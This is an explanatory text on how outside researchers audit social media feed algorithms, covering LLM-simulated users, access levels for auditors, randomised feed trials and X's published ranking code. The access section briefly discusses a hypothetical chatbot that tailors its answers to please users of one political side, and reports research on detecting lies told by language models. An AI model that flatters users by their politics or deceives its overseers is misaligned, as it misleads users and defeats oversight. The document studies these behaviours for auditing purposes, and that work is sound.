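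Averages over all users can also mislead. When the researchers divided the simulated users by their politics, they found that engagement ranking mostly favoured politicians close to each user's own views. Compared with the newest-first version, it showed far-left users 42 per cent more posts by communist members of parliament and 31 per cent fewer by members of the centrist party LREM. Averaged over all users, it showed posts by far-right members 70 per cent more often, which on its own looks like a bias towards the right. The simulation leaves out posts from accounts a user doesn't follow and does not adapt to what users do, so these numbers are not estimates for Twitter itself.

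### Language models as simulated users

A script that clicks on every recommendation may end up among extreme videos that few real viewers would reach. Morosini and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-4o, to decide how their simulated users behaved. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey organisation's classification of political views. Each persona controlled 80 accounts on X, for a total of 1,120. From 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, each account held eight sessions a day, four on the "For You" feed and four on the "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts first. GPT-4o was given the persona and the text of each post, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

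This design separates who a user appears to be from how the user behaves. In most audits the two change together. A volunteer of 60 doesn't behave like one of 25, and a scripted "conservative" differs from a scripted "liberal" mainly in what it does. Morosini and colleagues gave X a different age, gender or location for some of a persona's accounts and left the instructions to GPT-4o unchanged. The effect of the signal is then

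E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E stands for its average. The signal's two values, such as two ages, are s₁ and s₀, and π is the rule for behaviour, which is the same in both terms. The accounts can still act differently because they respond to different posts. A simple script could also follow the same rules at both stated ages, but it could not react to an unfamiliar post as a particular kind of person might.

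The researchers calculated how much more often each kind of post appeared in the "For You" feed than in "Following". The asterisks mark results that could be due to chance.

| Kind of post | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
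| Left-leaning | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

These are relative changes. Toxic posts made up only 3.9 per cent of the "Following" feed, so a 39 per cent increase brings them to about 5.4 per cent. On the simulated platform, the apparent bias mostly reflected users' own views, but on X, "For You" contained more right-leaning posts for both groups. The ranking may not be the only cause, since "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

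Changing a persona's age, gender or location had little effect on average, and none of the 18 average effects remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the effects differed between personas by more than chance would explain. Of 252 separate effects, 26 were significant at the 5 per cent level, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed these differences. Because each condition had only 20 accounts, the researchers treat the individual effects as exploratory.

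GPT-4o is not a typical user of X. Its instructions encouraged it to engage with at least one post in five. The Horus volunteers liked or retweeted posts far less often, although reading replies also counted as engagement for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o reacts oddly to certain posts, the comparison between two ages is still fairly safe, because the same oddity affects both. The sizes in the table are less reliable, because the feed adapts to those reactions. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on age and location when an account has little history.

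Language models can also operate the app itself. Scripts often break when a platform moves a button. *AuditAgent*, by Su, Chen and colleagues, describes agents that learn to search, scroll and click from an auditor's demonstrations and can cope with changes in layout. One proposed test checks whether a platform respects a user's decision to switch off personalisation. The agent builds up a history of interest in a topic, switches personalisation off, and flags a risk if the mix of topics hardly changes. Su and colleagues have not published findings from this design.

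A platform may also treat auditors differently from ordinary users, either deliberately or because its defences against bots react to them.

### How much access is enough

The auditors of these feeds had to build up histories slowly through accounts. With black-box access to the ranking model, they could submit the same history with two different ages and compare the results immediately. Researchers disagree about whether even black-box access would be enough.

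Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the finished model. Training data and code cannot replace this access, because the same data and code can produce many different models, and an auditor needs the finished one to see how the system will treat people. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test after the operator replaces a linear model with a deep network. Cen and Alur accept that these tests cannot establish whether the developers followed good practice.

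Casper and colleagues had already argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately, so she may not know whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter added to it. With access to the model's weights, she can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure.

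They give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor could try many conversations and still miss the ones in which it does so. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could not adapt its answers to the user's politics. This would be stronger evidence than test conversations, although a failed search might only mean that the classifier was too weak.

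The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. How much the number of possible inputs matters depends on what the audit must establish. To compare approval rates, an auditor can randomly sample about 1,440 applicants from each group, however many different applications are possible. As with the earlier pairs of applications, about 3,000 random queries will usually catch a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases. That may be enough for clerical errors in loan decisions, but not for a failure that must never happen or one that someone might provoke deliberately.

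To test how much access helps an auditor, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries these networks could make, how large they were and how much of the audited model they could see. When the larger of these networks estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced their average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing the model's internal values reduced it by only 1 to 3.

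Access mattered more when the operator might be dishonest. In another task, the operator sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different case. An auditing network given only yes-or-no answers could not detect these substitutions better than chance, however much data it had. When it was also given the model's raw score and internal values, the chance that it rated a substituted answer as more suspicious than a genuine one rose from 50 to roughly 70 per cent.

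Detectors of lies by language models scored 92 per cent when trained on 100 transcripts with one layer of internal values, and 90 per cent on the same measure when trained on 3,000 transcripts without any. With full access and the most data, the score fell from 99 per cent on the kind of lie used in training to 67 per cent on other kinds. More access did not always help with these other kinds, and sometimes made the results worse.

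The first two tasks used very small models with five inputs, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial lender or feed. The results still suggest what an auditor with limited access should ask for. If she wants to compare approval rates and trusts the answers, she should ask for more cases before she asks for weights. If she suspects the operator is giving her false answers, more yes-or-no decisions may not help, and she should ask to see the model's scores and internal values.

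Operators usually resist such requests because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own calculations on the operator's computers without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on site, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside access to the internals of the most advanced AI systems is still very limited, and even black-box access often depends on the developer's consent.

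## Randomised experiments on ranking

A volunteer's feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking system favours anger, or because the volunteer follows angry people. An auditor can separate these explanations with a *randomised experiment*, in which she assigns users at random to one of two rankings and compares the groups.

### Why the auditor needs no theory of the ranker

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a platform's algorithm affects the warmth users feel towards supporters of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each user i has two possible answers: Yᵢ(1) after some weeks with the algorithm, and Yᵢ(0) after the same weeks with a *chronological feed*, which puts the newest posts first. The difference is the effect on that user, and the *average effect* is

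average effect = average of Yᵢ(1) − average of Yᵢ(0)

| User | With the algorithm | With a chronological feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 50 | +10 |

The average effect here is 40 − 45 = −5. No auditor could fill in this table, because each person has only one of the feeds during the trial. But if a coin toss decides which feed each person gets, the people with the algorithm and the people without it are each a random sample of all the users. With thousands of users like these four, the auditor would find an average of about 40 in one group and 45 in the other.

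Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The calculation is the same whether the ranker is a short weighted sum or a network with billions of weights.

With the significance level and power from the loan example, the auditor needs about 15.7/d² users in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ). That is about 390 users for an effect of 0.2, 1,090 for 0.12 and 17,400 for 0.03. She needs fewer if she knows each person's answers from before the trial.

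### Amplification on Twitter

When Twitter began to rank its main feed with machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on the chronological feed. This control group came to include nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the control group with a sample of 4 per cent of the other accounts. Its first author, Ferenc Huszár, had also commented on Rahimi's talk.

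They measured *reach*, the share of a group that saw at least one of a given set of posts in a given period, such as a day. The *amplification ratio* is then

amplification = (reach under the algorithm / reach under the chronological feed) − 1

Suppose a party's posts reach 12,000 of 40,000 users with the algorithmic feed and 2,000 of 10,000 users with the chronological feed. Reach is 30 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, so amplification is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5, or 50 per cent.

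The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The difference was greatest in Canada (167 per cent for the Conservatives, 43 for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176 for the Conservatives, 112 for Labour). In Germany, the difference could have been due to chance. The algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

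When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once, even if that user sees several of its politicians. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and every politician reaches 10 per cent of users with the chronological feed and 20 per cent with the algorithm, an amplification of 100 per cent. In the chronological feed, no user sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 20 per cent of users. If the algorithm keeps the first party's audiences separate, that party's reach rises to 40 per cent. If it shows both of the second party's politicians to the same people, that party's reach stays at 20 per cent, and its amplification is zero. An auditor checking a platform for political favouritism should therefore decide in advance whether to measure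 the amplification of a party's combined audience or of its typical member.

The trial doesn't show that the ranker uses politicians' party. Conservative politicians may use Twitter differently, for instance by writing posts that draw more replies, and Huszár and colleagues don't determine the cause. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it favours accounts that post often.

### Whether users want what the algorithm shows them

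In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in the United States about their own feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed without displaying them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person to rate each tweet. They compared two feeds of the same person at the same moment and did not assign people to feeds, so the person's choice of accounts could not by itself explain the differences.

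The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and people felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets (0.17). People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (0.06), but liked the ranked political tweets less (0.18). In Twitter's own trials, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent is a poor guide to what people say they want.

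Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and hostile, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore make feeds calmer but more one-sided, although a platform could choose from far more tweets than the twenty or so in this experiment.

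Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 X users with their values. They collected the users' "For You" and "Following" feeds in September and October 2024 and asked about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from followed accounts tended to fit a user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that did not. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers suspect that replies are the cause. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm may have treated those replies as a sign of interest.

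Epstein described the study as observational, so it can't show by itself that replies caused the mismatch. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported the explanation, writing that predicting replies had been the largest cause of such posts and that these posts fell by an order of magnitude after X gave much more weight to replies to friends. A trial that withheld this change from a random group of users would be better evidence. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a browser extension by the same team that re-orders a feed by the user's stated values. The extension could have the same drawback as the third feed Milli and colleagues built.

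### The 2020 election trials on Facebook and Instagram

A person who feels worse about her political opponents just after reading a tweet may no longer feel that way the next day. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting changes during the 2020 US election in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, part of a project that Meta ran with outside academics. There were around 40,000 volunteers, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). For three months, a random group of them had chronological feeds on Facebook or Instagram, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

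People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge or in *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party.

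Two further trials in the project also changed feeds without detectably changing attitudes. One hid all reshared posts on Facebook. In the other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent for a random group among 23,377 Facebook users. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight measures of attitudes, but not smaller ones.

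In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found a problem with Guess and colleagues' comparison of chronological and ranked feeds. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed in the middle of the trial, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

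Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimated from separate data that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent during the emergency period. If the changes caused all of this fall and applied throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This figure is rough because the periods overlap only partly and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

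### Trials without the platform's help

X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers can run a trial by paying people to stay on one of them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, did this with 4,965 active US users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Beforehand, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second.

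About 15 per cent of participants did not stay on their assigned feed. The main analysis still counted them in their original groups, because people who switch back may differ from people who don't, and regrouping them would have undone the randomisation. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and asterisks mark results that could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
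|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6* |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9* |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0* |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8* |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2* |

The last row suggests why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20 per cent more likely to appear and liberal ones about 3 per cent. People new to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. If the same thing happens on Facebook, years of ranking had already influenced which accounts appeared in the chronological feeds in the Meta trial.

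However, the researchers randomised only the new feed, and participants had chosen their original feed. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

Researchers can also re-order a feed themselves. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this for 1,256 Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Their browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed before it appeared. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week,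 the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in US polarisation. The estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.1-degree change runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

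This trial compared X's feed with altered versions of it, so it shows that hostile posts affect people's feelings, but not how much X's ranking as a whole does. The method is also limited because outsiders have little access to the full pool of posts a platform could have shown, as *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such trials, points out. To add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds.

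*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension on a larger scale, randomly assigning 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings. These rankings changed people's feeds on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, they reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees.

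### Why the results differ

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. A reduction of 0.03 standard deviations is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. Like Guess and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation from replacing one feed with the other. The shifts they did find were in views on current events and policy priorities, which may change more easily than views of parties.

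The trials also tested different changes. Switching to a chronological feed alters many things at once. On Facebook, it showed users fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of content that they expected to matter.

On Facebook and Instagram, people saw less political content with the algorithm than without it, but on X they saw more.

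### Users affect one another

On a social network, one person's feed can affect another person's outcome, because people with ranked feeds write and share posts that people with chronological feeds also see. Statisticians call this *interference*. A simple comparison of the two groups wrongly assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own feed.

Suppose that without any ranking, 10 per cent of the posts people see would be angry. Once a platform ranks nearly everyone's feed, users learn that anger spreads and write more angry posts, so even a chronological feed contains 15 per cent angry posts. The ranker raises this to 20 per cent. A trial comparing the two feeds would find an increase of 5 percentage points, although ranking has added 10 in total.

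Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that their trial has this problem and expect it makes their figures too low. A control group of 1 per cent can't show what Twitter would have been like if it had never ranked anyone's feed. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the Meta trial, which could not detect whether ranking changes what people write. An auditor could assign whole groups of connected users to the same feed, but she would have far fewer independent units to compare.

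### Short trials and changing systems

Most of these trials lasted between a week and three months. The academic team's leaders, quoted in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, suggested that the Meta trials may have been too short to change attitudes, or that people had already been using the platforms for too long. Even six months is short compared with the years people take to build up a list of accounts to follow.

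Results also go out of date. Gauthier and colleagues studied X as it was in 2023 and published in February 2026. By then X had already replaced its prediction model, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), and in August it published a lower weight for replies. A permanent control group like Twitter's avoids the delay because the operator can repeat the comparison whenever the ranker changes.

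However, only the operator can keep such a group, and it decides who may study the results. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) observes that platforms often carry out the best audits, but that few are credible enough for others to take their results seriously. Meta could not block publication of the 2020 studies, and the academics had the final say on the analysis. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the studies rigorous but found that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a platform could also change its algorithm to look better if it knows it is being studied.

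Outside researchers avoid this dependence, but they have smaller samples and less information. Piccardi and colleagues could study only people who used X in a desktop browser, and Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to trust participants to report which feed they had used.

### One person's result

The average effect measures how the algorithm changes a group of users, but not how it changes each user. In the invented example, the average was −5 degrees, yet the algorithm made user A 20 degrees colder and user D 10 degrees warmer. An auditor can look at smaller groups, such as young Republicans, but the results are less certain because each group has fewer people. She still never sees both outcomes for any one person.

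Individual politicians on Twitter differed in the same way. The algorithm amplified some by up to 400 per cent, while others reached fewer people than they would have with a chronological feed. A Canadian Conservative in the latter group could learn from the trial that the algorithm had greatly amplified her party, but not why it had reduced the reach of her own posts.

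## Reading a platform's published code: the case of X

A politician whose posts lose reach on X can search the platform's published code for the reason. Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023, a few months before it became X, and was the first very large platform to do so in such detail. The company has since released several newer versions, and researchers have tested how much an outsider can learn from them.

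### From 1,500 candidates to one sum

The 2023 system built each "For You" feed in four steps, which Li and Gao describe. Software first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A logistic regression called the light ranker then shortened the list. A neural network called the heavy ranker took several thousand features of the user, the author and the post, and estimated the probability of each action the user might take. The last step combined these probabilities into a score:

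S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight Twitter gave that action. Li and Gao point out that the probabilities are forecasts of what users will do, whereas the weights are the platform's own judgement of what each action is worth. An auditor can read that judgement directly, even though she can't read the forecasts from the network's parameters.

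Social Media Today lists weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost, 0.5 for a like and 0.005 for watching at least half of a video. A reply that the post's author engaged with counted far more, 150 times as much as a like according to Bekavac and Mayer. Leaving the other actions aside, suppose the network makes these predictions for two posts:

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | Score with a reply weight of 5.0 |
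|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.070 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.059 |

With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.087 and B scores 0.015 + 0.004 + 0.108 = 0.127, so B ranks higher although the user is much less likely to like it. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If X had changed nothing else, A would now rank higher, since the order switches at a weight of about 6.8. But the 2026 formula has dozens of other terms, so this example doesn't show how the current feed would order the two posts.

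Even such a short list is easy to misread. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023), an early reading of the code, reported that a reply was worth 27 reposts. With the weights above, a reply was worth 27 likes but only 13.5 reposts. Messing may have seen different numbers, since Twitter changed the file soon after publishing it, or someone may have confused likes with reposts.

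### What outsiders could learn from the formula

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the release of the formula a big deal, because no major platform had published one before. He welcomed that it seemed to have no term for passive behaviour such as pausing on a post, because people pause on posts they would never choose to share. The formula also gave negative feedback a large weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want.

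The first observation is already out of date. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, X now adds 0.004 to the score for every second it expects the user to spend on a post.

Most of what Narayanan wanted to know was not in the code. Even the formula was missing, because engineers adjusted its weights often and stored them separately, so Twitter had to publish them in another file. Twitter withheld the trained models, which in his view it could not release without violating users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside the company could run the ranker to find out why a post had reached one person and not another. Twitter published the code for training the models, but Narayanan considers the data much more important. Two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

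He also warned against treating a change in score as a change in reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 2 or 4, and many people concluded that subscribers got two to four times the audience. Quadrupling post A's score would raise it from 0.087 to 0.348, well above B. But a post already at the top of a feed would gain nothing, and one near the bottom might still rank too low for anyone to see. If the extra views brought more likes, the network would predict more likes from the next viewers, so the effect could also be larger than fourfold. Only Twitter could have measured the effect on reach, by running an experiment.

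Some early readers misunderstood what the code was for. Some reported that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, but Messing found that the relevant lines belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product. Others announced that they had found the ranking weights, when they had found the settings of a search tool.

### Could better weights keep unreliable sources down?

Once the formula was public, outsiders could ask what would happen if X changed it. Li and Gao wanted to know whether the formula helps posts that link to unreliable websites. They noticed that in a weighted sum, whatever the weights, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. With the 2023 weights, raising the probability of a like by 27 percentage points added as much to a post's score as raising the probability of a reply by one point. Li and Gao regard replies and quotes (reposts with a comment)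 as more thoughtful than likes and plain reposts, which take one click.

Li and Gao could not experiment on X, so they built a simulation from 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. About 2 per cent of these posts linked to websites on their lists of unreliable sources or mainstream news outlets. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts with unreliable links, and 46 per cent on posts with mainstream links. Li and Gao trained a network of the same type as the heavy ranker to predict four actions. They then calculated how much exposure 5,000 posts, half of them with unreliable links, would get under various scoring rules.

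The most effective rule was a threshold on predicted replies and quotes:

new score = S × σ((R − θ) / s)

R is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how sharply the rule takes effect. The function σ, which logistic regression also uses, rises from near 0 to near 1 as R passes θ.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and s is 0.1. One post has predicted probabilities of 0.6 for a like, 0.3 for a repost and 0.02 for a reply, so its weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.87. Another has probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so its weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.675 = 0.875. These scores are nearly equal, but under the threshold rule the first falls to 0.08 and the second only to 0.75.

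Li and Gao compared this rule with 2,083 different sets of weights. About three quarters of the sets moved exposure towards posts with unreliable links, but only 1 per cent of them had at least half the threshold's effect. The largest effect was 75 per cent of the threshold's, but that set counted only quotes, which no platform is likely to do. Among sets that kept the order of posts close to the original, the largest effect was 24 per cent of the threshold's.

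They also tested a version of X's 2026 change, with weights of 5.0 for replies and quotes. It had no measurable effect on exposure to unreliable links and left the order of posts almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.995). Reversals like the one between posts A and B must therefore be uncommon, at least in the simulation, probably because posts that are likely to get many likes are usually also likely to get many replies.

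The benefit of the threshold was modest too. With θ at 2, the share of exposure going to posts with unreliable links fell by 8 per cent of its previous value. These posts already received only 37 per cent as much exposure as the others on average, so the rule increased the lead of mainstream sources, although Li and Gao describe it as narrowing a gap. The rule also demoted misleading posts slightly less than others, both in a sample of 400 posts rated by a language model and in a check of 805 posts that X's own users had flagged as misleading.

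It may also be wrong to treat replies as a sign of thought. Epstein and colleagues suspected that X's feed fills with posts that clash with users' values because people reply to them, so a threshold on replies might do little to limit infuriating posts. Li and Gao's network used only 18 features and did not learn from the changed feeds, so it can't show how X's users would respond.

### Tracing the 2025 code back from the feed

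The older repository grew to about 615,000 lines after X updated it in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer audited this version, and had to decide which parts to read. They started with the code that assembles the finished feed and followed each decision back to whatever produced it. At every step they checked whether the live feed could actually reach the code in question. They stopped when they found the origin of a decision or when the trail left the published files. They then sorted the components into four tiers:

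| Tier | What X published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The main ranking process drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose part of their score |
| Interface only | The request for a result, but not how X produces it | The AI model Grok labels posts as spam or low quality |
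| Opaque | Only a name | A table lists "evergreen" posts, which X can retrieve in extra ways |

One example is a reply by a paying subscriber that the system may recommend to someone who doesn't follow the author. An auditor can confirm that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. She can also see that the software requests fifteen predictions from an outside service, but not the model that makes them. The software then multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because it is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the viewer doesn't follow the author. This leaves 56 per cent of the score, but X can override both multipliers when the system runs.

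Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live code depends on something X had not published. The missing pieces include the ranking model, Grok's instructions, the definitions of its labels, the switches that turn whole components on or off, and the weights in the final sum. The code names 30 of these weights and gives each a default value of 0.0, so a reader who took these defaults literally would conclude that every post scores zero.

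X's treatment of paying subscribers had become harder to audit since 2023. X no longer applied the explicit multipliers of 2 and 4. Instead, it passed the author's subscription status to the ranking model as an input, and the model could raise or lower the score by an amount that nobody could read from the code. To measure that amount, an auditor would need to run the model on pairs of posts that differ only in the author's status. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for this comparison.

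They also found that Grok can label each post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and they found no published filter, score or model input that uses it. But the software can record how many posts of each kind a user receives, along with the user's ID. This recording is off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what X does with the records.

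Checking whether code was reachable prevented several mistakes. X had left parts of the 2023 system in the repository, though the 2025 feed never used them. This old code contained 36 references to settings that no longer existed, including 17 engagement weights. An auditor who counted these references would have wrongly criticised X for hiding settings.

### The releases of 2026

In January 2026, X started a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not audit. Its ranker is the transformer described earlier, which replaced a network that used thousands of hand-made features. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, X withheld the weights in the final sum "for security reasons", so outsiders knew less about them than in 2023. The release also left out the training data.

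| Release | Ranking network | Weights in the final sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Training code, no trained model | Published in a separate file |
| September 2025 | Neither code nor trained model | Defaults of 0.0 |
| January 2026 | Transformer code, no production model | Withheld |
| May 2026 | A small trained transformer | Withheld |
| August 2026 | Training and serving code, with small versions to run | Published |

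In May, X added a small trained model with two transformer layers, and a program that used it to find and rank posts. But Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the main software could not be built because X had left out a file containing more than sixty settings it referred to, including the weights for likes and reports.

X published the weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the main ones:

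| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | +20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending in a private message | +5 |
| Following the author | +4 |
| Reposting | +1 |
| Liking | +0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

The weights in X's code multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. X's engineers added a note explaining this the day after many people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. If the chance of a like is 10 per cent and the chance of a report is 0.01 per cent, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts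 0.023.

The size of a weight therefore partly reflects how rare the action is, so the table doesn't show that X considers muting an author worse than blocking one. An auditor would also need X's predictions to compare the weights fairly.

X also changes the score after adding up the terms. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third keeps 43.75 per cent, and later ones keep at least 25 per cent. Original posts by people who follow each other get an extra 15 on the reply weight, for a total of 20. If posts A and B both qualified for this, A would score 0.10 and B 0.179 on the three actions in the example, so B would rank first again. An auditor who knew only that X had cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 would draw the wrong conclusion about these posts.

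The weights have kept changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's AI-assisted reading of a release in early December, reports that the weight of "Not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, which he describes as a higher penalty. But the weight of a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "Not interested" offset 86 likes in August and 79 in December. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the order of the sums unchanged, so an auditor who compares two versions should look at the ratios between weights. Frequent releases at least let her date such a change, whereas the older repository received only two substantial updates in its first two and a half years.

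### What X still withholds

X's head of product told TechCrunch, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, that people could now run the ranker outside the company. They can run the software, but not the model that ranks users' feeds. Onyx Digital Intelligence, a blog, quotes X's documentation as saying that the production model has more layers and wider embeddings than the small trained one. X supplied artificial data and reduced settings for the August code, so outsiders can check that training works but can't find out what the production model has learned.

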